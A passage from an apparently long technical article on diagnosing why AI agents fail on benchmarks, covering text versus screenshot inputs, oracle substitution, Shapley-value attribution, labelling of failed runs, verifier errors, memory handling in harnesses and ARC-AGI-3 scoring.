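| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 3.89 | 0.57 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | over 10 | 0.42 | 4.89 |
| Random actions | 0.18 | – | 0.52 | – |
| People | over 10 | – | over 10 | – |

Without text, all six models played about as badly as a program that picked actions at random, so the scores were almost no use for comparing them. With text, the larger models did much better and the differences between models became visible, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, got worse at Flappy Bird.

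Most scores stayed far below the human mark even with text. This suggests a limit beyond perception, such as poor prediction of where the ball will go, although a better description might have helped further. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reached the human mark in Pong with text. Its failure to extract the facts from the screenshots explains its low score with them on that level.

The larger models gained most, whereas Hu and Frank found that demanding test methods hurt small models most. The formula *pq* from the first section can reconcile the two findings, with *p* as the probability of a good choice and *q* as that of correct perception. Perfect perception would raise the pass rate to *p*, a gain of

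*p* − *pq* = *p*(1 − *q*)

In these games *q* was close to zero for every model, so the gain was roughly *p*, which is higher for models that choose better. In Hu and Frank's tests, the larger models probably handled the demand itself better, so their *q* was already high and they had little left to gain.

Zheng and colleagues chose games whose state, they argue, text cannot summarise without significant loss. Text descriptions still helped, at least on simple levels, because an incomplete description can be more useful than a complete picture that the model can't interpret. The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones do better from screenshots alone. GPT-5 averaged 43.4% of the human score across all five games, compared with 26.6% for GPT-4o, but Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the text test with GPT-5.

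The effect of text can also depend on what other help the model gets. Zhang and colleagues tested models on four puzzle games with two aids that they could switch on and off separately. The perception aid was a text description of the board taken from the game's data. The memory aid kept recent moves in the prompt and had the model reflect on them. The table shows some average scores over three runs.

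| Model and game | No aid | Memory only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| o4-mini, Candy Crush | 110.7 | 202.3 | 32.0 | 487.3 |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck. The text helped the two stronger models a lot, while memory did not help. Every object on a Sokoban board is visible, so text from the game's internal record described the board more accurately but revealed no hidden information. GPT-4o scored zero in all four conditions, which suggests a limit in planning.

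In 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles, memory helped GPT-4o. Random play scores about 100, and memory raised the model's score from well below that to slightly above it. Memory probably stopped the model from repeating invalid moves, a fault that Zhang and colleagues observed in weaker models, so the gain is weak evidence of skill at the game.

The Candy Crush result shows why switching on one aid at a time can mislead. Text alone lowered o4-mini's average by 78.7 points and memory alone raised it by 91.6. If the effects simply added up, both together would have given 123.6, but the score was 487.3. The interaction is the difference:

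487.3 − 202.3 − 32.0 + 110.7 = 363.7

A tester who had tried only the text would have concluded that it was harmful. Still, the size of the interaction is very uncertain, with only three runs and a reported spread of ±198 in the last condition.

BALROG, a 2024 collection of six existing games including the dungeon game NetHack, provides the game state as text, with or without a picture. Comparing the two conditions shows how adding a picture affects a model that already has the text, but not how the model would do with the picture alone.

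Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, objects that BALROG does not systematically study how the form of the observation affects performance. Agentick's 37 small grid games can present the same state in five forms: a grid of text symbols, ordinary prose, a structured record, a picture and arrays of numbers. It scores an agent as

(agent's return − random return) / (reference return − random return)

so that 0 means random play and 1 matches a strong program written for the game. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0.228 with the symbol grid and 0.181 with prose. The grid preserves the layout, while prose forces the model to reconstruct it from sentences.

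The choice of text format mattered less than whether the model could reason before acting. When Qwen3.5-4B had to answer without reasoning first, it scored only 0.023 with the same grid. Berseth warns that the five forms do not all carry the same information, because objects in the picture can hide others. The published results include no language model that worked from the pictures, so they do not show whether text works better than images.

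### When text is the handicap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. The board has up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Some harnesses send the board to the model as integers, each standing for a colour.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) presented the first level of one game to Gemini 3.1 Pro in four ways. A person needs about ten actions to finish the level.

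| What the model received | Actions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The board as 4,096 integers | 200 to 300 | Failed |
| A picture of the same board | 12 to 24 | Passed |
| The picture and a computed description of its structure | 12 | Passed |
| The picture, the description and the ability to run Python code | 6 | Passed |

The integers contain every cell of the board, so the first failure came from their arrangement, not from missing information. In a list written row by row, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 numbers apart, although they touch on the screen. To find a path, the model must reconstruct thousands of such relations, and according to Banwait it repeatedly ran into walls. In Agentick's text grids, by contrast, the symbols stand for objects such as a gold key or a red door, which spares the model much of the work of recognising them.

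This test ran each condition once, on one level. It shows that the model could finish the level from a picture, but not how often integers cause failure or how large the average effect is. Banwait calls it an exploratory diagnostic and does not explain why two conditions have a range of actions instead of a single count. The last condition also let the model search for a route with a program, so the fall from 12 actions to 6 doesn't measure the value of a better description.

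In a second comparison, on a harder level, the model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots. With a briefing that explained what each object did and how the game worked, it finished in six actions. This result supports the claim that the model could plan once it knew the rules. It doesn't establish Banwait's conclusion that the model could plan all along and had merely misperceived the board, because the briefing supplied the rules, and ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test whether a player can discover them.

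Tests of Banwait's full agent also suggest caution, because the briefing and its map made far less difference than in the single trial. On 25 public games, the agent scored 63.5% with them and 59.4% without them. It used a different model, and its computed briefing contained no official rules. In both runs the agent could examine the board with Python code, which may explain why it managed without the briefing, since a model that struggles to read 4,096 integers can still write a program that finds the walls.

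Banwait's agent gives the model a description that states what code can measure as fact, for example that the player can reach an object in six steps. The description presents an object's purpose as a guess, together with one action that would test it. On 23 games not used to develop the system, the software recovered every cell of the board from a screenshot. Its guesses were much less reliable. It correctly identified the object that the player controls in 6 of 14 games and the gauge of remaining moves in 10 of 20. If the description had stated these guesses as facts, the interface would have misled the model in more than half of the cases where it named the player's object.

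### The trade-offs side by side

| | Text made from the screen | Direct state access |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The software may misread or mislabel an object | The values are exact, but the model may not know what they mean |
| Losses | Layout, colour and details that seemed unimportant | Anything the tester did not read out, often including appearance |
| Additions | Interpretation, such as calling a shape "the goal" | Possibly facts that no user could see |
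| A pass, after failures with screenshots | The facts were on the screen, and the model could use them in this form | The model could use the facts, which may not have been on the screen |
| Another failure | The model may lack the ability, or the description may be wrong or incomplete | Misreading the picture is no longer a possible cause, but the format may be |
| Preparation | Software that can interpret pictures of the program | Access to each program's internal data |

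Accessibility trees have features of both text replacement and direct state access. They come from the program's own record and can include off-screen text, but they depend on the labels that developers supplied. A tester can exclude privileged information by removing every entry not currently visible, but the agent must then be able to scroll.

A person can help check either kind of text. Following Firestone's advice to give people the machine's limits, the tester hides the screen and asks someone to do the task from the model's input. If that person can't tell which box to push, the description is probably missing something. If the person finishes without making a decision that the test was meant to measure, the description leaves out part of the task by supplying that decision.

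A failure with full access to the state can still be an interface failure, because the same text can suit people and models differently. A person given 4,096 integers could colour in a sheet of squared paper and solve the level from that. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed with the same exact and complete record of the board, then passed with a picture. A tester should therefore try at least one other format before calling such a failure a capability limit.

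## Finding the step that failed

Giving the model text instead of a screen corrects only errors of perception. An agent that still fails may have chosen the wrong action, or chosen the right one and carried it out badly. Testers have two main ways to find out whether a run failed at perceiving, deciding or acting. In oracle substitution, they replace one step of the agent's work with a known correct answer and measure how much the success rate rises. In labelling, a person or a model reads the record of a failed run (the transcript or trajectory) and identifies the step that went wrong.

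### Supplying the right answer for one step

The web agent SeeAct is an early example of oracle substitution. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) divided each of the agent's steps in two. First, OpenAI's GPT-4V looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a car rental site. A grounding stage then had to find that button in the page's code. In the best automatic version, a small ranking model picked 50 likely elements and GPT-4V chose among them in multiple-choice questions.

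In the oracle version, people read GPT-4V's description and carried out the action it meant. On 90 tasks on live websites, this raised the number of successes from 34 (37.8%) to 46 (51.1%). Correct grounding therefore recovered a net 12 of the 56 failures, about 21%. The other 44 tasks failed even when a person found the buttons, so bad grounding can't have been their only obstacle.

The researchers also scored single steps on saved copies of websites, using three sets of 30 tasks. With multiple-choice grounding, 39.1%, 32.7% and 42.0% of steps were correct, compared with 61.9%, 65.0% and 62.1% with human grounding. On the live sites, human grounding made the most difference on tasks that needed many actions, as one would expect if errors accumulate. An agent that grounds 95% of its actions correctly and never recovers from a miss would get through four actions 81% of the time, but fifteen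 only 46%.

The gain from correct grounding also depends on which grounding method it replaces. In another version of SeeAct, the harness drew numbered boxes on the screenshot and GPT-4V had to give a number. Only 20.3% of steps succeeded this way on the first set of tasks, so human grounding raised the success rate by 41.6 points, compared with 22.8 points when it replaced multiple choice. The researchers examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but gave the wrong number. In 54 of them, the target had no numbered box, and GPT-4V made up a number when it should have answered that none applied. This was the model's error, but no number would have led to the target. Oracle substitution correctly located the problem in the grounding stage but did not show that part of it lay in the harness.

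A human oracle can also help too much. If GPT-4V wrote only "click the search button" on a page with two search buttons, a sensible person would pick the relevant one, and that choice is part of deciding what to do.

GPT-4V is long obsolete. Recent experiments more often replace the agent's perception with correct information, because a simulator can supply it automatically. *PRISM* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 45 tasks in a simulated environment. The agent succeeded on 74% when the simulator listed the visible objects and on 62% when a vision model made the list from the agent's camera view. Randomly deleting 40% of the objects from the true list lowered success only to 64%. The vision model lowered success more because its errors were systematic. A randomly deleted object will probably be back in the next list, but one that the vision model can't recognise may never appear.

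*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. The researchers asked models to write programs that play 16 browser games without further help. The programs read the screen using either correct software the researchers supplied or software the model had written. On a scale where 0 is the worst result of any tested model on each game and 1 is the best, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored 0.255 with the correct software and 0.013 with its own. Qwen 3.6 Plus fell from 0.600 to 0.052.

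Tong and colleagues attribute the collapse to perception errors that grew as they passed through the program, but most of it could have come from bad helper functions. The supplied software included helper functions as well as code to read the screen, and these functions can do some of the player's reasoning, such as working out whether a jump is safe. When the researchers removed only the helper functions, Luna's score fell to 0.036 and Qwen's to 0.120. An oracle for perception has to supply only what is on the screen. Otherwise, the measured effect of perception includes part of the decision.

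*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving models two kinds of correct information improved their success on 870 simulated household tasks. A rule-based program carried out every action a model requested, except when the researchers had planned a failure, so poor motor control could not explain a failed run. The model normally received only images and had to judge from them whether, say, a tap was now off. Telling it the true state of every visible object raised success by 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points across ten models, while telling it whether its last action had worked raised success by 6.8 to 12.4 points.

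The researchers warn against concluding that models are worse at checking results than at seeing, because the two kinds of information differ in amount and in how directly they bear on the task. A model given a list of object states still has to work out which ones matter, whereas "your last action failed" is practically an instruction to try again.

The study also includes a rough modern counterpart to SeeAct's comparison. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.1% of tasks when it could name the object it wanted, and on 36.6% when it had to point to the object in an image, even though it had three times as many actions available when pointing. The 5.5-point drop isn't due only to pointing, because the pointing version also removed a command for finding objects by name. People succeeded on about 95% of tasks in both versions. Most of the gap between the strongest model tested and people remained when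 the program handled both the pointing and the movements.

### Why the order of substitution matters

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in the web shop. A tester can correct its perception by giving it an accurate description of the page, correct its actions by making each click land where the model intended, or do both. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the tester corrects | Tasks passed |
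|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Perception | 50 |
| Action | 30 |
| Perception and action | 95 |

Correcting perception first adds 50 − 20 = 30 points, and correcting action then adds 95 − 50 = 45. Correcting action first adds only 30 − 20 = 10 points, and correcting perception then adds 95 − 30 = 65. The agent is the same in both cases, but the gain from each correction depends on the order. A tester who tries only one order could therefore name either step as the bigger problem.

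The reason is that some runs have two things wrong with them. If neither correction ever does harm, the 100 tasks divide like this:

| Tasks | What they need |
|---|---|
| 20 | No correction |
| 30 | Correct perception only |
| 10 | Correct action only |
| 35 | Both corrections |
| 5 | Something else |

In each of the 35 tasks that need both corrections, the agent misreads the page and would also miss the button. The verifier can't detect the effect of making only one correction, because the task still fails. If the corrections are added one at a time, all 35 passes are attributed to whichever comes second.

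One remedy is to average over the two orders. Perception then gets (30 + 65) / 2 = 47.5 points and action gets (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5. These add up to the full gain of 75 because the gains in each order already do. If *v* is the number of passes after a given set of corrections, then for perception (P) followed by action (A)

[*v*(P) − *v*(none)] + [*v*(P, A) − *v*(P)] = *v*(P, A) − *v*(none) = 95 − 20 = 75

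The middle term *v*(P) cancels, which leaves a total of 75. If we start with action instead, *v*(A) cancels in the same way, so the average over the two orders is also 75. Averaging gives each step the tasks that it alone would fix plus half of the shared 35, so perception gets 30 + 17.5 = 47.5 and action gets 10 + 17.5 = 27.5.

This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied it to agents with four parts: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. For *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

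φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other parts. The factorials give the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. With two parts, each weight is one half. The number of combinations to test is 2ⁿ, so four parts take 16 sets of runs. The researchers did not supply correct answers. They started with a weak model in all four roles and replaced it, role by role, with the model under test, so their values measure improvement over that weak model.

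Adding a component can also lower an agent's score. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components commonly added to agents. The planning component lowered accuracy on a question-answering test by an average of 2.9 points. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent with all five components got 24% right, while the best combination of three got 43%.

Interactions as strong as the one in the invented example do occur. Wei, Fang and colleagues built an improved harness for one model, Qwen3.8-27B. A program that stopped the agent from repeating itself added 3.9 points on its own. Two other components, a memory of what the agent had seen and a check on each action's result, together added 5.4. All three added 18.8, 9.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. Without the program, memory and checking made the agent so cautious that it often ran out of actions.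 The program limited how much the agent explored and retried.

The average is convenient for a summary, but it counts each of the 35 shared failures as half a perception failure, when each one needed both corrections. A developer who fixed only perception would gain 30 points, not 47.5. When a tester has measured all the combinations, it is better to report them all and to say how many runs needed both corrections.

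### Labelling failed runs

Oracle substitution needs a correct answer at every step, including in situations that the agent reaches only because of earlier corrections. A simulator can provide these answers, but on a live website a person has to supply them while the agent runs. Labelling needs only the transcript, so it is far more common.

Choi and colleagues, whose terms appeared in the web shop example, used four labels for failures: misunderstanding the task, misreading the screen, missing the target with a click, and "hidden operation blindness", in which the right action is not visible until the agent does something else, such as opening a menu. In their example, an agent had to create a bookmark folder through a menu it hadn't opened, but it pressed a keyboard shortcut that only shows or hides the bookmarks bar. This is not an interface failure if the harness lets the agent open menus,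 because a person would have faced the same screen.

A model judge applied the labels to runs by GPT-5.4-mini, and a run could receive more than one. On OSWorld, a test on desktop programs, 82.6% of the labelled runs showed a misunderstanding of the task, 73.1% a misreading of the screen, 67.1% a hidden operation and 27.5% a missed click. On WebForge, a web test, missed clicks were the most common at 70.0%, and hidden operations were at 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the many small targets on web pages and the many menus in desktop programs. So a ranking of an agent's weaknesses on one kind of software may not hold for another.

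The results differ again in games with fast movement. In *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 Atari games from the screen, and the game paused while the model decided. A model judge then examined 100 turns in which GPT-5.4 had gone wrong, 50 with high reasoning effort and 50 with low.

| Type of failure | High effort | Low effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in reading the state, such as where a ball is heading | 37 | 29 | 66 |
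| Planning error despite a roughly correct reading | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Other | 10 | 9 | 19 |

These figures are shares of failures, not failure rates. Misreadings may make up a larger share at high effort only because the model made fewer planning errors, so the increase doesn't show that thinking longer made the model misread more often.

The balance of errors is different when an agent can read a program's internal state. *StateAct* (2026) describes such an agent for long desktop tasks. Of 79 tasks that it did not complete perfectly, an audit attributed 38 to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction, and 14 to finishing on a wrong path or with a weak check of the result. The comparison with *AtariBench* is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it fits the idea that planning errors become visible once an agent no longer struggles with the screen.

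### Symptoms, causes and stated reasons

A run often contains several errors, some caused by others. If the web shop's agent mistakes the billing form for the delivery form, it may then type into the wrong field, misunderstand the error message and press Save six times. A reader could justify labeling the run with any of these four errors.

Choi and colleagues give a run every error label that applies. Their four rates for OSWorld add up to about 250%, so an average run has two and a half labels. Although 82.6% of runs were labeled as misunderstandings, better understanding alone wouldn't necessarily have made all of them succeed. An early error can also hide a later one. If an agent opens the wrong page, we can't tell from that run whether it would have clicked accurately on the right one. When the researchers added old screenshots to the agent's input, misunderstandings and misreadings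 became less common, but missed clicks rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. They think the extra images distracted the model. It's also possible that more runs got far enough to need an accurate click, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

The alternative is to give each run one label, for the earliest error that made it fail. This avoids counting consequences of that error as causes of the failure, but it requires judging hypothetically whether the agent would have recovered from the error and succeeded.

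*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a less subjective procedure for navigation agents. It compares what the agent perceived, remembered, planned and decided with the output of expert models at each stage. A large discrepancy shows where the agent departed from the expert models, but not whether the departure mattered, since a different route may work just as well.

A model's stated reasons for its actions are also an uncertain guide to which step failed. In one game in *AtariBench*, GPT-5.4 wrote that no shark was visible while a white shark was on the screen, but its moves were still reasonable. Of the 66 misreadings in the table, the judge could link only 46 to a wrong action. In the other 20, the action was still sensible or the connection was unclear. Fu and colleagues caution that a stated rationale may not fully explain an action. A mistake in a written plan is therefore some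 evidence of what caused the failure, but does not prove it.

### Is the verdict right?

A tester should first check that a run recorded as a failure really failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 public runs that five web and desktop tests had recorded as failures. Of those verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these runs, the agent had met the goal but the verifier rejected its solution. In the other seven, the task was broken. Another five of the 150 runs left too little evidence to decide whether the verdict was right.

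In one case, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the verifier marked the run as a failure. In another, an agent searching for restaurants got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. A third task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. Labelling these runs as failures of planning or perception would have blamed the model for faults elsewhere.

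The rate of wrong verdicts varied by test. The auditors found none among 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, and five among 23 on WebArena. These samples are too small to rank the tests. Because the audit covered only failures, it doesn't show how many passes were undeserved. As a rough illustration, if an agent passed 60 of 100 tasks and the audit's error rates applied to its 40 failures, about four of those failures would really be passes and two would be broken tasks. The corrected result would be about 64 passes on 98 valid tasks.

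Other audits have also found verifiers that accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Veritas* (2026) reports such errors in the official verifiers for 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. The researchers confirmed each case by running an example. One verifier for a genetics task did not penalise the agent for listing genes that didn't belong. An automatic checker described in *VeriCUA* (2026) passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official program had marked as failures, and the official program was wrong in about 18 of them.

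When a run fails, people tend to suspect the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own verifiers, 24 of which had rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had initially blamed the model. Three of the investigations began because several attempts had failed in the same way, which is a useful warning sign. Formatting can also hide a correct answer. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a Llama model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry runs, but 17 of those runs stated the correct value in ordinary prose.

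Dong and colleagues first checked the verdicts, then labelled the cause of each failure by its earliest decisive error. Of the 122 genuine failures, they attributed 48 to poor checking or ignored feedback, 43 to planning and 17 to carrying out actions, while 14 fitted none of these or remained ambiguous. The most common fault, in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Missed targets accounted for only nine failures, or 7%, far below the rates Choi and colleagues report. The two studies used different agents and tests, but they also assigned labels differently, and counting every error gives more missed clicks than counting only the first decisive one.

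Raters agreed much less about causes than about verdicts. The audit used two model judges from different companies and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The judges gave the same verdict on 92.7% of runs. Since most of the runs were genuine failures, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 75%, so κ was 0.71. For causes it was 0.41.

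Two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the model judges disagreed. The groups reached a κ of 0.59 with each other, but only 0.19 to 0.32 with the models. This set deliberately includes the hardest cases, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably better. Still, the share of wrong verdicts in the set ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the judge, so the 15.3% is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

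Raters also need to see what the agent saw. When the auditors removed the screenshots from the transcripts, leaving only actions and messages, one judge changed 12 verdicts and the other changed 13. The first judge then detected 8 correct solutions that the verifier had rejected, down from 14, and the second detected 6, down from 10.

### Treating a label as a hypothesis

Transcripts are worth reading because they reveal faults nobody thought to test for. *SCUBA* examines an agent's failure in Salesforce's software and finds that its page reader had missed the Add button, which made the task impossible. An experiment on planning would not have found this. Even when METR sorts failures by how easily someone could repair them, somebody has to read what happened first.

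But labels can't show how many failures a repair would fix, as Zhou and colleagues found when they repaired the desktop commands that readers had blamed. Testers can measure this directly with oracle substitution, at least for the step they chose to correct. A transcript can help them choose that step, and they can then use substitution to check whether they chose correctly.

In Fu and colleagues' work with *AtariBench*, their judge labelled some failures as errors about where objects were. In one example, a model described a car as being to the right of the player when it had already passed to the left. The description matched an earlier picture in the same prompt, so the researchers gave the models 28 such cases again, once with the full history and once with only the current picture. The error appeared in 11 answers with the history (39.3%) and in 3 without it (10.7%).

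From the transcript alone, it seemed that the models couldn't judge positions. The experiment shows that in some cases they could, and that older pictures supplied by the harness had probably misled them. Chance also played a large part, since 17 of the 28 answers were correct the second time even with the history included. With so few cases, the size of the history's effect is uncertain, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

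*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed cause of failure by building new tasks. Suppose an agent calculates a total correctly but stops before saving the report, and the proposed cause is that it treats the calculation as the end of the job. The system creates at least three "sibling" tasks that also require a saved file but change the subject, data or format. It checks that a reference solution passes each task and that doing nothing fails, then runs the same agent on them. It classes the error as a behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs.

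Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and harness and grouped them under 536 descriptions. People accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. This is better evidence than one reading of one run, because a cause that a judge imagined is unlikely to predict what the agent does next.

A failure that recurs across sibling tasks could still come from the harness rather than a capability limit, since the tasks all use the same harness. An agent would fail every sibling task if its harness silently discarded saved files or ended the run after the first long answer. To distinguish these problems from a fault in the model, the tester needs a matched comparison with a different harness.

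In the web shop, the transcript might show that the agent meant to press Save but its click landed 300 pixels to the left. The tester can replay the run from that point with the click in the right place. If the address is then saved, the misplaced click caused the failure, and the coordinates in the transcript show whether the model or the harness misplaced it. If the run still fails, there is another problem, and the tester has to look for it in the steps that follow.

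## Memory between steps and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

Replaying a run with one step corrected works best when the fault lies in that step. An agent can also fail because something it learned much earlier has dropped out of its input. Suppose the web shop's agent learns at step 5 that the customer has two accounts, one closed. If the harness has deleted the message containing this fact by step 45, the agent may open the closed account and change the address there. The model didn't have the fact in its input when it chose, although the transcript makes the error look like carelessness.

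A model can use only what the harness puts into its context, so the rule for what to carry over from earlier steps is part of the interface, like the choice between a screenshot and a text list. When a conversation outgrows the context window, a harness may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). It may also prompt the model to write notes in its replies. Many models write private reasoning before each visible reply, and the harness can send that reasoning back on later turns (retained reasoning) or discard it.

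### What a lost fact costs

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) measured the effect of dropping old messages in short artificial tasks. The model saw a fact early in each task and much later had to pick it from ten options. In one version it could look the fact up again by taking an extra step, and in the other it could not. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model, did 200 tasks in each condition.

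With the full history, Luna was right every time. With only recent messages, it was still right in all 200 tasks where it could look the fact up, because it did so. When it couldn't, it was right in 15 of 200 tasks (7.5%), close to the 10% expected from guessing. Once the message containing the fact is gone, the model receives the same input in ten situations that need different answers, so Heng's limit of one in *k* applies.

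Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, succeeding 200 times when it could look the fact up and never when it couldn't. It scored below Luna without the lookup because it never guessed. The scoring gave no credit for declining to answer, although that was arguably the better response.

Lencevicius also added one sentence to the instructions, inviting the model to include in its reply any context it wanted to keep. Luna's success rate without a lookup rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of tasks, and it used the fact correctly in all of them. Lucky guesses roughly account for the remaining successes. Inviting the model to take notes therefore gives it a way to remember, but only if it writes down the fact it will need.

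### Games without instructions

The fullest public dispute about memory in agent tests concerns ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that Banwait used to compare integers with pictures. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of reasoning, made the games. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games: 25 that anyone can play, 55 "semi-private" games kept for testing models through their developers' services, and 55 kept for a competition.

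The player can press a few keys or click on a cell of the board, and has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The game waits for each move, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly. Later levels combine what the player should have learned on earlier ones, so memory is important. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

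The score compares the number of actions with what people needed. If a typical successful person finished a level in *h* actions and the agent took *a*, the agent's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the foundation stops an agent after five times the human number. Unfinished levels score zero. Within a game, level *l* has weight *l*, so the score for a game with *n* levels is

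*E* = Σ *l* *S*ₗ / Σ *l*

with both sums running from 1 to *n*. A cap prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for later ones that the agent never finished. The overall score is the average over all games.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These numbers look like a complete inability to play, but the formula exaggerates that impression. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15. An agent that finished the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as a person, would score

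(1/15) × (1/4)² ≈ 0.42%

An agent that played the first level of 6% of the games as well as a person, and finished no other levels, would score about the same.

Squaring also increases the penalty for forgetting. In Lencevicius's tasks, a model that could look a fact up again needed only some extra effort. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that has forgotten what a key does can press it again, but the extra actions lower its score. If a person needs 20 actions and the agent uses 20 to relearn the controls and another 20 to solve the level, it scores 25%, even though its solution took no more actions than the person's.

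### The foundation's argument

The foundation decided that its official scores would use no special harness. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this decision with results from a harness that a team at Duke University built. The argument has three factual premises:

1. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no special harness.
2. On the same game, it scored 97.1% with the Duke harness.
3. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways.

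The foundation concludes from these that neither reading the boards nor the message format limits frontier models, since a model with the right handcrafted strategy can solve such games through the existing format. It also concludes that specially built harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence, because their success doesn't carry over to new games.

According to the technical report, the Duke harness let the model write and run Python code to retrieve and transform information from its record of past actions. A few lines of code can find every red cell, compare two boards or retrieve a move from 200 turns ago. The harness therefore changed how the model could read the game and what it could remember, as well as how it could plan. This contradicts a premise of the first conclusion, that the harness left the model to read and remember the boards in the ordinary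 way.

If a failure disappears when a harness makes reading and remembering easier, that is a reason to suspect that reading or remembering was the problem, not evidence that they weren't. The 97.1% result does support the weaker claim that the messages contained enough information for Opus 4.6 to solve the game with the help of code. Later work by NVIDIA supports a similar claim for a newer model. Its agent, AVO, used Claude Opus 5 and finished all 183 levels of the public games, although it received each board only as text. But AVO can run commands and has a lasting memory, so this result doesn't show that Opus 5 could finish them without either. And in Banwait's single trial, the form of the board did seem to matter.

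The second conclusion is more plausible, but the two games are odd examples of it. The foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses for three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. TR87 isn't one of the three, so the harness that scored 97.1% on it apparently did carry over to a new game, though it didn't carry over to BP35. The report says that results across the full set were sharply divided between success and failure, which is better evidence than either game alone, but it gives no overall rate.

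The foundation is also cautious about harnesses because a harness can produce a high score that doesn't reflect the model's ability. It released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A harness that contains hints about the games falls somewhere between that one and a neutral harness, and an outsider may find it hard to tell where.

### What the official harness left out

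Even the "no harness" setup needed a program to decide which earlier messages to send again. The launch instructions required the model to reply with the exact action to take. They also included the sentence, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The model therefore had to write a plan in that reply to remember it.

In June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT and Gemini models had replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", and so had left themselves no notes. Other models had left themselves notes by thinking aloud in their replies. ARC Prize changed the instructions to say explicitly that the model could carry context forward. It did not rerun the six models it had already tested, which would have cost an estimated $40,000. Those six presumably include the four from launch.

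The missing notes could be blamed on either the models or the instructions. The instructions mentioned that replies carried over, and a good note-taker might have used the replies to keep notes. But they also asked for the exact action, and a model that gave only that was following them. Either way, the GPT and Gemini models had almost no record of their own thinking when they got their early scores.

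This affects the ARC Prize Foundation's earlier diagnosis of why models failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It found that the models noticed the effect of an action but didn't turn it into a general rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and finished levels without understanding why. GPT-5.5 would name the right idea but then go on to consider others, moving from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. The foundation called this a failure to "compress" observations into a theory.

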